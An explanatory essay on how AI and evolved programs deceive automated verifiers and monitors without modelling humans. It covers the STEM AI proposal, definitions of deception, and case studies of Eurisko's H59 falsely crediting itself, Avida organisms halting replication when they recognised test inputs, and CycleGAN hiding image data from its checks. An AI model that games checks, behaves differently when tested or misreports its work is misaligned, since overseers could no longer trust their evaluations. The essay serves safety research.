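# How AI systems can deceive automated verifiers and monitors without any model of humans

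## The claim that an AI without models of humans would deceive less

Deception by an AI system usually means causing a person to believe something false. For example, a model might deliberately underperform on a safety test so that its developers will release it. To do this, the model must have learned something about people, at least what its developers are looking for. A few AI safety researchers have therefore asked whether developers could build a powerful system that never learns about people, by training it only on subjects such as mathematics and engineering.

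An AI that has never learned about people might still deceive those who read its output. It might also deceive the software that would grade most of its output during training by checking proofs, running tests, or simulating designs and scoring the results.

A *human model* is a representation inside an AI system of how people think, judge, approve or make mistakes. A network that predicts whether people would approve of a described outcome contains one. *Training without human models* withholds human text, human feedback and tasks about people to try to keep the system from forming such a representation.

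### The STEM AI proposal

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes one version of this idea, called STEM AI. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. They would then use transparency tools, methods for working out what a neural network computes internally, to confirm that the model considers nothing beyond these technical problems. Hubinger gives protein folding and nanotechnology as examples of useful work for such a model, and he thinks the economic gains from this kind of work could exceed those from any other form of advanced AI.

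For Hubinger, the safety benefit is that a STEM AI would lack the ability "to trick us to nearly the same extent" as a model with a detailed picture of human behaviour. He is comparing the models' ability to deceive people, and he makes no claim about how easily a STEM AI could get a false result past a program.

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) argue that a system can hide its activity from people or manipulate them much more easily if it has a good model of their psychology, because it can infer what mistakes they make and which loopholes they overlook. They add that when a system knows a subject but not its judges, the fact that an answer looks good is better evidence that it is good.

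Hubinger doubts that the proposal is safe as it stands. He expects the best possible STEM AIs, in the limit of training, to have goals that bring them into conflict with humans, because some intermediate goals, such as acquiring resources, serve almost any final goal. The sandbox is supposed to prevent this in practice, but he points out that a model that reasons only about things inside its sandbox could still create other models that reason about things outside it. For example, a model that designs software might write a learning program, and the sandbox condition doesn't limit what that program learns about.

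He sees two possible repairs. Developers could try to prevent the model from running any internal search towards an objective, or they could permit only "myopic" search, where the model picks its output by a fixed standard and not by the output's consequences. He leaves open which is right. Both depend on transparency tools, and when discussing a different proposal in the same paper, he thinks it could be very difficult to make such tools reliable against a model that is actively trying to trick them.

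Avoiding models of humans also makes a STEM AI less useful. It could not help align other AI systems to human wishes, because its safety depends on not modelling humans. Hubinger worries that it might give people technology that makes advanced AI easier to build but no more likely to be aligned.

A person or a system still has to judge the model's answers during training. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that some existing safety methods built around human feedback might work without human models if a purely algorithmic system replaced the human. Those methods would then depend heavily on the algorithmic system.

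### How code reaches a verdict

An *automated verifier* is code that accepts or rejects an output, such as a proof checker, test suite or simulator.

A proof checker takes a statement and a proof, both written in a formal language with exact rules. It confirms that each step of the proof is an axiom, a definition, an earlier result or the outcome of applying a permitted rule of inference to earlier steps. If every step passes and the last one matches the statement, the checker accepts the proof, which can be a million lines long and unreadable to any mathematician. The checker cannot determine whether the formal statement captures the theorem somebody wanted.

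A test suite is a collection of tests, each of which runs a program on some input and compares the output with an expected answer or a condition the output must satisfy. The program passes if every comparison succeeds. A suite can try only a finite number of inputs, so a pass is direct evidence about those inputs and indirect evidence about the rest.

In a simulator, the output under test is usually a design, such as the body plan of a walking robot, or a controller. The simulator uses equations for gravity, friction and collisions to compute each part's new position from its old one, in small time steps. A scoring rule then computes a number from the result, such as the distance travelled in ten seconds. Developers accept outputs that meet a threshold or keep the highest scorers. The score depends on the simulated physics, which approximates real physics well in some conditions and badly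 in others.

A *monitor* is code that measures or records what a system does while it runs, so that unwanted behaviour can be stopped or removed. It might log the files a program opens, or count how often the program copies itself, and halt the program when a measurement crosses a limit. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) describes a monitor called a shield, which checks an action against a safety condition and substitutes a safe action if the check fails.

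All of these programs respond to something narrower than what their makers care about. A *false acceptance* occurs when a verifier passes an output that fails the task the verifier was meant to check. Suppose a developer wants a program that sorts lists of numbers, and writes a test that runs the program on a hundred lists and checks that no number in the output is smaller than the one before it. A correct sorting program passes, but so does a program that always returns an empty list, because an empty list has no two numbers out of order. GenProg, an automatic program-repair system, once produced such a program. The test has no bugs, but it never compares the output with the input, so it cannot detect that numbers are missing. Other false acceptances come from bugs that prevent the verifier from carrying out even the check its author specified.

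### Evolutionary search and reinforcement learning

A single accidental false acceptance does little harm. False acceptances become a problem when a procedure generates huge numbers of candidates and keeps whatever the verifier passes.

Evolutionary search is the simpler of the two main procedures. It begins with a population of candidates, which may be programs, circuit layouts or robot bodies, often generated at random. A scoring program assigns each candidate a number called its fitness. The search discards low scorers and copies high scorers, making small random changes to the copies and sometimes combining parts of two candidates. It then scores the new population and repeats the process, perhaps for thousands of generations. No candidate contains a plan for raising its score, and the search has no information about why a change helped. A change that raises the score spreads through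 the population whether it improved the design or triggered a fault in the scoring program.

Reinforcement learning usually works on a single system, called a policy, which takes in a situation *s* and gives each available action *a* a probability π(a | s). The policy acts, and a reward *R* comes back. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy's internal numbers, θ, so that actions followed by high reward become more probable. In one basic form the adjustment is

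Δθ = α (R − b) ∇ log π(a | s)

where ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction of change in θ that makes the action more probable, α sets the size of the step, and b is a baseline such as the average reward so far. Now let a verifier supply the reward, with R = 1 for acceptance and R = 0 for rejection. A genuine solution and a false acceptance both give R = 1. If the policy produces either of them in the same situation, the reward term in the formula is the same, and the algorithm reinforces both. If the loophole is easier to stumble on than the solution, the policy will find it sooner and the algorithm will reinforce it more often.

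The result is called *reward hacking*, which means raising the score that training rewards without doing the task the score was meant to measure. The term also covers evolutionary search, where the fitness score plays the role of the reward. Neither procedure requires the candidate or policy to contain a representation of the verifier, let alone of a person, though a policy may develop one if that helps it score.

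### Two senses of deception

Whether reward hacking ever counts as deception depends on the definition of deception, which researchers often leave open. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) cites an earlier review of 18 papers on deceptive algorithms in games, and 39% of those papers gave no formal definition of deception.

Philosophers have traditionally held that to deceive someone is to intentionally cause that person to have a false belief, according to Fallis and Lewis's *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*. Biologists find this definition too narrow. Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* flash the mating signal of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that respond. It would be odd to deny that this is deception, even though the females presumably have no intentions about what a male believes.

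The philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed a definition in 2010 that makes no mention of minds. He starts from a measure of how much information a signal *m* carries about a state of the world *q*:

I(m, q) = log₂ [ P(q | m) / P(q) ]

The measure is positive if the signal raises the probability of the state, negative if the signal lowers it, and zero if the probability stays the same. A signal carries misinformation if it lowers the probability of the state that actually holds or raises the probability of a state that does not. Skyrms counts misinformation as deception when senders send it systematically and benefit from it at the receiver's expense.

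Fallis and Lewis analyze one of Skyrms's games, which involves an invented species. Its females are terrestrial, amphibious or purely aquatic, with equal probability, and males must choose where to mate. Terrestrial and amphibious females send one signal, and aquatic females send another. When an amphibious female signals, the probability that she is terrestrial rises from 1/3 to 1/2, which is about 0.585 bits of misinformation. The male's best response is to go to the beach, where she gets a payoff of 10 and he gets 8. If he had known her type, she would have got 2 and he would have got 10. She is therefore a deceiver under Skyrms's definition. But her signal amounts to "I am terrestrial or amphibious", which is true, and it raises the probability that she is amphibious by exactly as much as the probability that she is terrestrial. Fallis and Lewis object that Skyrms's formula classifies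 many signals as misleading when they are not. They keep his idea that a deceptive signal is a misleading one that the sender benefits from sending.

*Deception* (Artiga and Paternotte, 2017) also drops the requirement of a benefit, because human white lies are deception even though they can help the listener and leave the liar worse off. Artiga and Paternotte found no real examples in other species, so they invented some. They replace Skyrms's benefit with function, which they define as the effect that explains why a trait exists. Hearts pump blood and make thumping noises, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. A state is deceptive if its function is to cause misinformation, or to keep a target from acquiring some information, and it succeeds.

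This lets them separate deception cleanly from error. A capuchin monkey that mistakes something for a predator and gives an alarm call misinforms the troop, but such calls exist because they have been accurate often enough. The false flashes of *Photuris*, by contrast, exist because they fool males. *Deception as Mimicry* (Artiga and Paternotte, 2024) later refined the account in reply to critics, including Fallis and Lewis.

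*Functional deception* is a signal that misinforms its receiver and has persisted through selection because of how the misinformed receiver responds, whether or not anyone intends it. Recent selection is enough to give a trait a function, as Artiga and Paternotte argue in reply to the objection that deceptive traits are too unstable to count as adaptations. The definition doesn't restrict selection to living things, so selection over generations of computer programs also counts. The first time a random change in a program produces a false reading in a verifier, the event is an accident. If the search then keeps copying the program because of the false reading, the reading has acquired a function.

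Definitions written for AI tend to require more than this one. *AI Deception* (Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) also takes its definition from research on animal signals and sets intention aside. It calls a signal deceptive if it leads the receiver to a belief that makes it rational to act in a way that benefits the signaller. But it also requires that belief to differ from the signaller's own. This extra condition suits a language model better than a firefly or an evolved program, because it isn't clear that either of those has beliefs.

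*Intentional deception* also requires an agent that represents the truth and tries to cause a false belief. Because an AI system's intentions can't be observed directly, Sahbane and colleagues use definitions from earlier work by Ward and others that refer only to behaviour. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed the proposition to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed the proposition to be false. Roughly, it intends an outcome if it would have been willing to choose another policy had the outcome been guaranteed anyway. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) expresses the same idea by describing intended outcomes as the specific ones that give an agent its reasons for choosing its policy. Under these definitions, an agent deceives a target if it intentionally causes the target's decision, the target has a false belief, and the agent does not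 share that belief.

Sahbane and colleagues illustrate this with a small war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak. It knows its own type and chooses to defend or retreat. A target sees the choice but not the type, and wants to attack only a weak signaller. The signaller gains 2 for escaping attack and 1 for making the move its type prefers, which for a weak signaller is to retreat. If the target attacks whoever retreats, a weak signaller gets 1 by retreating and 2 by defending, so it defends, and the target wrongly treats it as strong. The test for intention fixes the target's move so that it never attacks. A weak signaller now gets 3 by retreating and 2 by defending, so it switches to retreating, which shows that it had been defending to prevent the attack.

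These conditions are looser than they look. The signaller defends whatever its type, so by the behavioural test it does not believe that it is strong, but it does not believe that it is weak either. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, has a stricter definition, which requires that the output misrepresent information the system has and that the system intend to mislead in pursuit of some objective. He uses two coins to show why output alone cannot establish that a system is deceptive. One coin decides whether a system will trade on inside information, and the other decides whether it will admit to doing so. A quarter of the time the system trades and denies it, and a researcher who looked only at the outcome would call that deceit. But the second coin is independent of the first, and nothing selects the denial for its effect on anyone. For the same reason,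 the coins would not qualify as functional deception on Artiga and Paternotte's account, though Shkolnikov would call the outcome functionally deceptive.

The two senses overlap, because a deliberate lie that works and gets repeated meets both definitions. Much of the difficulty is in telling which sense a behaviour fits. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) uses a scale from research on animals. The lowest level is passive deception, such as a stick insect's camouflage. The paper puts the image generator in a generative adversarial network at this level. In such a network, the generator produces images and a second network, the discriminator, tries to tell them from real ones. Training shapes the generator to get images past the discriminator, but the generator never decides to do so. The next level is conditioned deception, as when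 a dog whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. The highest level is complex deception, in which an agent acts *because of* the effect on another's mental state, as a poker player does when bluffing.

Smith and colleagues would distinguish the dog from the poker player by changing the circumstances. If the dog keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, it has probably learned a habit and has no view of what the owner believes. They apply the same reasoning to a language model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications. The training data rewarded favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. Smith and colleagues lean towards seeing this as a reflex rather than planned concealment,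 because the task was so narrow, but say that only further investigation could tell.

Whether code can be deceived depends on the definition of deception. A proof checker has no beliefs in the everyday sense. It comes close to meeting the behavioural test, since it accepts a bad proof as it would a good one and would have rejected the proof had its check exposed the flaw. However, the definitions that Sahbane and colleagues use apply to agents, meaning systems that would adapt their policy if their actions had different effects, and a proof checker does not adapt. Fallis and Lewis allow in a footnote that we might want to talk about deceiving simple machines. The functional sense of deception covers a proof checker because it requires only a receiver that responds.

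Under Britain's Fraud Act 2006, a person can make a false representation to a machine, such as a card reader, even if no human receives it. The *Fraud Act 2006 Explanatory Notes* explain that it would be artificial to treat such cases differently from false representations to people. The Act still requires the person making the representation to be dishonest and to know that it is or might be untrue. To meet that requirement when submitting a program to a test suite, an AI system would have to represent the truth about its program and something about what the suite checks, but it would not have to represent anything about the person who wrote the suite.

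## How programs in Eurisko and Avida misled the code that measured them

### Eurisko's record of discoverers

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat began developing Eurisko, a program for discovering new ideas, at Stanford in 1976. He applied it to number theory, chip design and several other fields. It also designed fleets for the war game Traveller, and Lenat won the game's national tournament with them in 1981 and 1982.

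Lenat wanted Eurisko to discover new heuristics as well as new concepts. A heuristic is a rule of thumb, such as "an operation that has often succeeded is worth generalising". Eurisko's heuristics could operate on one another. One might produce a variant of another, which Eurisko would then keep or delete depending on how well it did.

This required a record of how useful each heuristic had been. Every concept and heuristic had its own entry with labelled fields (Lenat 1983, *EURISKO*). One field held the entry's worth, on a scale from 0 to 1000. The worth of one type of weapon fell from 500 to 400 after Eurisko spent time looking for analogies with other weapons and found little. Another field named the entry's creator, either the person who had typed it in or the heuristic that had produced it.

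*Starting EURISKO* (Lenat, 1981), a log of one run, shows how Eurisko assigned credit. Each task on its list had a tag naming the heuristics that deserved credit for it. The heuristics wrote some of these tags themselves. H1, for instance, contained code that created a new task and tagged it with "H1". Another heuristic looked up the creators of new entries and deleted any creator that had produced a lot of garbage and whose worth had fallen too low. A heuristic's survival therefore depended partly on what Eurisko recorded it as having created.

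One of the first heuristics that Eurisko produced, H59, quickly reached a worth of 999 without doing any useful work. Lenat could not see what was so good about it, so he monitored it closely and found that whenever Eurisko made a new conjecture with high worth, H59 added its own name as one of the discoverers. The journalist George Johnson gives a slightly different version in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (1984), in which the heuristic searched the existing concepts for those with the highest worth and entered its name as their creator.

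H59 got its score from a false entry in the record of which heuristic had made each discovery. This is an example of *misreporting*, which means producing an output that makes a check record something false. Reward hacking doesn't always involve misreporting. In Traveller, a hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 became 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was enough to run the ship. This exploited a loophole in the rules without making any record false.

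Lenat found this kind of trick particularly hard to prevent. The heuristics had full access to Eurisko's code, so they could have changed any safeguard he added. He eventually put a small amount of code in a protected layer that the rest of the system could not modify.

Eurisko contained simple models of people. It kept entries for individual users and groups of users, and it guessed from a few keystrokes whether a new user was impatient or had a scientific background. During the Traveller work, Lenat also went through the results about every 12 hours of machine time, removing heuristics he thought were invalid and rewarding those he understood and liked. A heuristic could therefore have gained worth by appealing to him. But H59 only had to find a high number in one field and write its own name in another, which didn't require predicting anything about Lenat or any other user.

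The evidence for H59 is a short description by Eurisko's builder, who does not explain how the heuristic first arose. Others may now be able to investigate. White_Flame reports in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that programmers found Eurisko's code in a public archive in 2023, and that one of them has since run it with almost no changes.

### Avida organisms that stopped replicating during a test

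In Eurisko, the heuristic H59 could edit the records that determined its worth. Programs in Avida lacked that kind of access but misled a measurement by how they behaved during it.

Avida is software for studying evolution in populations of small programs that copy themselves, which researchers call digital organisms. The physicist Chris Adami started the project at Caltech in the early 1990s, and Charles Ofria, who helped design the software there, later continued its development at Michigan State University. *Digital Evolution* (O'Neill 2003) describes an organism's genome as a circular sequence of computer instructions. The first organisms can only copy themselves, but mutations sometimes give their descendants new abilities. Avida supplies the organisms with numbers and gives extra processor time to those that perform calculations on these numbers, which lets them replicate faster. Faster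 replicators spread through the population without any scoring program to rank them.

Ofria once tried to stop replication rates from rising. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2020) include his story in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection of 32 anecdotes they selected after asking researchers on digital evolution mailing lists for surprising results. Ofria contributed the story and is a co-author, so the account is first-hand, but he was recalling events from at least 15 years earlier. It is not a controlled study, and he doesn't report how many populations he ran or how often the behaviour evolved.

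Ofria was studying how organisms cope with high mutation rates. An organism can do well in these conditions by performing tasks that earn processor time, or by having a genome that mutations are less likely to damage. The second advantage can outweigh faster replication. *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates* (2001) confirmed a prediction that selection favours the group of related genomes with the highest average replication rate, so each genome's own rate may not be enough to predict the winner. Ofria wanted to study robustness to mutation separately, so he needed to prevent improvements in speed.

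He set the system to pause at every mutation and run the new organism away from the main population to measure how fast it copied itself. The system deleted any mutant that was faster than its parent and kept the rest. This test was a monitor in the sense used above. Other Avida researchers also screened mutations in this period. Richard Lenski, a microbiologist at Michigan State, told O'Neill about an experiment that tested every mutation before allowing or disallowing it.

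Replication rates stayed constant at first, then began to rise. Ofria eventually realised that every test gave the organisms the same input numbers. As Lehman and colleagues describe it, the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they recognised those numbers. In the main population, where the inputs varied, they replicated faster than their ancestors. This is *concealment*, behaviour that keeps a fact from showing up in a check.

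Organisms could hide their speed from the test because its inputs were fixed. They already read numbers to earn processor time, so a genome needed only a condition that changed its behaviour when particular numbers arrived. The anecdote doesn't give the order of the mutations, but the condition could have come first. A mutant that stopped replicating on the test numbers would have passed the test, since it was no faster than its parent there, and it would have lost little in the main population if those numbers rarely came up. The test would then have missed any later mutation that made the mutant's descendants replicate faster on other numbers. This could also explain why replication rates stayed level before they rose, because the condition would have had no benefit until a faster routine appeared.

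Ofria told the story to *Discover* (2005) many years before the collection appeared, so he is less likely to have misremembered the main point. The magazine's version differs only in that the organisms stopped processing numbers during the test, with no mention that they stopped replicating. Either behaviour would have worked, because the test deleted only mutants that replicated too fast. A minimum replication rate would have caught organisms that stopped replicating, but not those that gave up their extra processor time and replicated at the normal speed.

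Ofria described the organisms as playing dead, but they could not have had a model of him or anyone else. Their genomes were lists of instructions, and they received numbers but no human text or feedback. Ofria's wishes affected them only by determining which mutants the system deleted. A genome that responded to the test numbers would have survived even if nobody had been watching.

### Random inputs and organisms that passed by chance

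The *Discover* article ends there, so the only evidence for what Ofria did next comes from Lehman and colleagues. Ofria changed the test so that its inputs came from the same random distribution as those in the main population, and organisms could no longer use them to distinguish the test. This helped, but replication rates continued to rise.

The organisms now performed the tasks that sped up their replication only some of the time. An organism that did a task half the time had a 50% chance of skipping it during the test and surviving. The anecdote doesn't include how they varied their behaviour, but they could easily have used the random inputs. For example, an organism could do the task only when the first number it read was even. It would follow the same rule in the test as in the main population, and it would pass if the first number in the test was odd.

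A simple model shows why this was enough for rates to rise. Suppose that an ordinary organism leaves two descendants in each round of replication, and one that uses a faster routine leaves four. A variant uses the faster routine with probability *p*, independently each time, and the system tests it once, when it first appears. It passes with probability 1 − *p*. If it survives, it leaves an average of

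2(1 − *p*) + 4*p* = 2(1 + *p*)

descendants per round, so its numbers grow by a factor of 1 + *p* relative to its ordinary neighbours. If 100 such variants appear, their expected number after *n* rounds, relative to a group of 100 ordinary organisms that stays at 100, is

100(1 − *p*)(1 + *p*)ⁿ

This holds as long as the variants remain a small part of the population.

| How often the variant uses the faster routine | Number that pass the test | After 2 rounds | After 4 rounds | After 10 rounds |
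|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A quarter of the time | 75 | 117 | 183 | 698 |
| Half the time | 50 | 113 | 253 | 2,883 |
| Three quarters of the time | 25 | 77 | 234 | 6,735 |
| Always | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The variants that use the faster routine a quarter of the time lead at first, because most of them pass the test. By the fourth round, those that use it half the time have overtaken them. Most of the three-quarters variants fail, but the survivors multiply so quickly that they lead from the fifth round onwards. A variant that always uses the faster routine never passes. The test therefore removes the most consistent fast replicators, which lets less consistent ones spread.

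Testing each mutant several times would remove more of them. If a mutant uses the faster routine with probability *p* in each test, and the system deletes it for being too fast in any of *k* independent tests, its chance of passing is (1 − *p*)ᵏ. With ten tests, only about one in a thousand of the variants that use the routine half the time would pass, and about one in 18 of those that use it a quarter of the time. But a variant that used it a twentieth of the time would still have a 60% chance of passing. It would then gain 5% on its neighbours in each round, enough to double its relative numbers in about 14 rounds. Repeating the tests at the start would therefore slow the rise in replication rates but might not stop it.

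Testing every organism again in every round would be more effective. In the model above, each round would then multiply the variant's relative numbers by (1 + *p*)(1 − *p*), or 1 − *p*². This is below 1 for any variant that ever uses the faster routine, so all such variants would decline. But the result depends on the size of the advantage. If organisms using the faster routine left four times as many descendants as those using the ordinary one, a variant that used it a third of the time would lose a third of its number to the test each round and still grow by a third overall.

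In Ofria's procedure, a new mutation triggered a test, so a lineage that kept mutating would have faced more than one test. How much this slowed the organisms would depend on how often they mutated and how the system measured the parent's replication rate, which the anecdote doesn't specify.

### Measuring replication in the live population

Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each lineage in the main population. As organisms ran, the system eliminated any that would otherwise have replicated faster than their ancestors.

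Organisms no longer had a separate test to detect. Stopping or slowing down would still have kept an organism's measured rate low, but it would also have removed the advantage, because an organism spreads by replicating quickly in the same population where Ofria was measuring it. Using a faster routine only occasionally was also less useful, because one lucky result no longer let an organism remain, and any increase in its replication could count against it later.

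This kind of monitoring worked in Avida partly because Ofria could measure exactly what he wanted to prevent. He could also tolerate a fast replicator running briefly before the system removed it. Live monitoring would be less useful against behaviour that did serious damage the first time it occurred, or that had no measurable effect until much later.

Accurate measurement also depends on keeping the measurements out of the programs' reach. Eurisko updated its worth scores while its heuristics were doing their real work, so H59 had no separate test to recognise. It got a high score because it could write to the record of discoverers. In Avida, an organism could change how fast it replicated, but nothing in the anecdote indicates that it could edit the rate Ofria's system recorded.

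## How an image network hid data from its own consistency check

The organisms in Avida kept their true speed from being measured by behaving differently during the test. CycleGAN, a system that translates pictures from one style into another, had no separate test to recognise, because software checked its pictures throughout training. The pictures passed while carrying data that the checks missed.

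### Two checks that conflict

*Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (Zhu, Park and colleagues, 2017) introduced CycleGAN for tasks such as turning horses into zebras or aerial photographs into street maps. Developers often train translation networks on matched pairs, such as a photograph and a map of the same place, but pairs can be expensive, and for some tasks they don't exist. CycleGAN needs only a collection of photographs and a collection of maps, which don't have to be matched.

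It trains two networks, called generators, at the same time. One, *F*, turns a photograph *x* into a map *F(x)*, and the other, *G*, turns a map *y* into a photograph *G(y)*. Without photographs paired with their maps, no program can compare *F(x)* with the correct map, so the training relies on indirect checks.

One check comes from discriminators, networks that learn to tell real images from generated ones. The map discriminator rates overlapping 70-pixel-wide patches on how much they look like parts of real maps, and training adjusts *F* to raise these ratings. A second discriminator does the same for photographs. The map discriminator never receives the source photograph, so a realistic map of the wrong streets would pass.

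Zhu and colleagues added the cycle-consistency loss to rule this out. They compare it to translating a sentence from English into French and back, which should return the original sentence. The loss is

L = E‖G(F(x)) − x‖₁ + E‖F(G(y)) − y‖₁

Here *G(F(x))* is the photograph that *G* reconstructs from the generated map, and *F(G(y))* is the map that *F* reconstructs from a generated photograph. The bars with the subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding pixel values, and E means the average over the training images. The loss is zero if every reconstruction is identical to its original. Zhu and colleagues multiplied it by 10 and added it to the losses from the discriminators.

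For maps and photographs, the two checks conflict. A street map might show a building as a plain grey block, which could match photographs of many different roofs. The generated map has to contain enough information to reconstruct the actual roof, or it will do poorly on the cycle-consistency loss. But it also has to look like a map, which wouldn't show the roof, to do well with the discriminator.

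CycleGAN can satisfy both by storing the missing details as tiny variations in the map's colours. A 256-by-256-pixel colour image, the size Zhu and colleagues used, contains 196,608 brightness values. If *F* can raise each value by one level out of 256, lower it by one, or leave it alone, these choices can encode up to about 39 kilobytes, which is enough for a compressed photograph of that size.

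Training can produce this encoding without either generator planning it. Each training step computes how small changes to the map would affect the reconstruction error and adjusts both generators to reduce it. If a faint variation in the map happens to help *G* put a dot in the right place, training strengthens both the variation and *G*'s response to it. The discriminator counteracts this only if it can detect the variation.

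### Roof details in a blank patch of map

Zhu and colleagues had noticed that reconstructions were often close to the originals even for maps and aerial photographs, where one contains much more information than the other. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler explained this in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (2017). Steganography means hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary.

They trained CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps, making 500 passes through the data. Then they gave it a photograph it had not seen in training, of an area that included a white roof with a pattern of black dots. In the generated map, the roof was solid grey. In the photograph that *G* reconstructed from this map, the dots were back in exactly the right places. Something similar happened with nearly every aerial photograph they tried, and when they trained CycleGAN on other kinds of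 images.

When Chu and colleagues amplified the contrast between neighbouring pixels, a fine texture appeared in parts of the map that had looked solid grey. A real map processed the same way lacked this extra texture.

To test whether *G* was using the texture, they added random noise to generated maps and measured how much the reconstructions changed, averaging over 50 photographs. The change was close to its maximum once the noise had a standard deviation of 3 brightness levels out of 256, too little for a person to notice. Saving the map as a JPEG, a format that discards fine detail, destroyed the reconstruction. Noise that varied smoothly from pixel to pixel had much less effect. *G* therefore got most of its information about the photograph from the fine texture and relatively little from the visible streets and buildings.

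In another test, Chu and colleagues pasted a tree onto a grass field in one copy of the photograph and in a different place in a second copy, then recorded how each edit changed the generated map. When they added both changes to the original map, *G* produced a photograph with both trees and no unexpected defects. Each tree had altered the map far beyond its own location, but *G* could still reconstruct the tree when they removed the distant changes. Adding a tree's pattern to an entirely different map did not reliably produce a tree, so the code also depended on its surroundings.

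Chu and colleagues connect these results to adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to make a network give a chosen or mistaken output. They picked a target photograph and an unrelated map, then repeatedly adjusted the map's pixels to bring *G*'s output closer to the target. With virtually any starting map, the adjusted map looked the same as before, but *G* turned it into the target photograph. This procedure minimises almost the same quantity as the cycle-consistency loss, so they argue that ordinary training amounts to a continual adversarial attack by *F* on *G*.

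In a normal attack, responding to the alterations does not reduce the target network's loss. Here, *F* and *G* are trained to reduce the same loss, and the alterations needed to control *G*'s output became smaller as training went on. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising behaviour in machine learning, describes this as collusion between networks and also classifies it as reward hacking.

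### What the checks missed

The map discriminator did not detect that the maps contained details of the photographs. *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs* (Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko, 2019) suggests that this is hard for a discriminator because it is never given a real and a generated image with the same content. The cycle-consistency loss could not detect the details either, because it compares only the first and last images in the cycle, and the map is the image in between.

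The reconstructions matched the originals, and the loss measured the match correctly. But Zhu and colleagues wanted a low loss to indicate that the translation was right, and the hidden pattern allowed the loss to be low even when the translation was wrong. Bashkirova and colleagues give an example from a CycleGAN that turned video game frames into maps labelling each object by colour. It labelled a car as part building and part tree, then reconstructed the car perfectly. This is a false acceptance, because the loss was supposed to penalise translations that lose the content of the original.

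CycleGAN did this without any information about how people think. In the experiment by Chu and colleagues, it trained on photographs, maps and the values of its own losses. People had designed the maps, so it learned something about what they draw, but it had no text, ratings or feedback to show how they judge an image. The pattern was also invisible to people, but nothing in the training measured what a person could see, and the pattern only had to be faint enough to get past the discriminator.

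### Whether this is only compression

All of this can also be described without reference to hiding. Zhu and colleagues note that CycleGAN amounts to two autoencoders, networks that convert an image into some other form and then recover it. An autoencoder's intermediate form is supposed to contain whatever the recovery requires. *ALICE* (2017) proves that a probabilistic version of cycle-consistency is an upper bound on conditional entropy, which here is the uncertainty about the photograph that remains once the map is known. If the loss is low enough, the map must therefore identify the photograph. On this reading, the network produced what its developers asked for, a map from which a network could recover the photograph.

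*StegoGAN* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers often regard the effect as a quirk of optimisation that a little noise or blur can fix. The paper adds that when one kind of image has content with no equivalent in the other, the network can reconstruct that content only by hiding it in the translated image.

This explains the dots on the roof well, but not every case. Utz, Weise and colleagues (2023), in *Focus on Content not Noise*, used CycleGAN to turn masks, simple drawings of where cell nuclei should be, into realistic microscope images. A microscope image has room to show every nucleus in the mask, but in one severe example the generated image showed only one. The other generator still recovered the whole mask almost perfectly. Utz and colleagues think the discriminator had little effect on this because an image with some nuclei missing still looks real. Bashkirova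 and colleagues also found hidden signals when they translated between videos of two actors performing the same actions, where each image had exactly one counterpart. In these cases CycleGAN could have shown the information openly, but a hidden code was enough to keep the loss low.

The pattern is faint because of the discriminator, so compression doesn't explain its faintness either. The cycle-consistency loss puts the details in the map, but it lets them take any form that the other generator can decode. When Zhu and colleagues trained CycleGAN on street scenes with that loss alone, its output no longer resembled the label maps it was supposed to produce, and the share of correctly labelled pixels fell from 58% to 10%.

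That is enough to count as concealment, but it is less clearly functional deception. The pattern gives *G* accurate information and gives the discriminator no false information about the photograph. However, Artiga and Paternotte also count withholding information from a target as deception, and the pattern's faintness may have that function.

### Repairs to the training method

Most repairs are meant to destroy the pattern before the second generator receives it, so that storing details in it no longer lowers the loss. Bashkirova and colleagues added weak random noise to the generated map. They also tried an extra discriminator that receives a photograph and its reconstruction in random order and has to pick the fake.

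To estimate how much hiding remained, the researchers replaced every colour in a generated map with the nearest colour found in real maps, which removes subtle variations, and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. On Google Maps images, the error grew by 21.8 with ordinary CycleGAN, 12.3 with noise and 7.5 with the extra discriminator. The last figure may partly reflect another change, because the researchers also cut the two weights on the cycle-consistency loss from 10 to 1 and 2 in that run. On the video game images, the version with the extra discriminator still stored hidden road markings.

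Chu and colleagues had hoped that preventing the networks from hiding data would force them to learn more meaningful translations, but the improvement was small. Accuracy in turning photographs into maps rose from 23.3% to 24.2% with noise and to 24.1% with the extra discriminator, while a network trained on matched pairs reached 30.1%.

Löhdefink and Fingscheidt (2022), in *Improving Performance of Semantic Segmentation CycleGANs by Noise Injection*, got a larger gain on street scenes by rounding the values passed between the generators. The average overlap between predicted and correct regions rose from 39.4% to 45.1% when they allowed four possible values, but fell to 7.7% when they allowed only two. They infer that the rounding prevented hiding, but the reconstructions were almost as accurate as before. Their label maps had 20 channels, so even with four values per channel each pixel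 could carry 40 bits, more than the 24 bits in an ordinary colour pixel. The generators may therefore still have had room to hide data in a coarser code.

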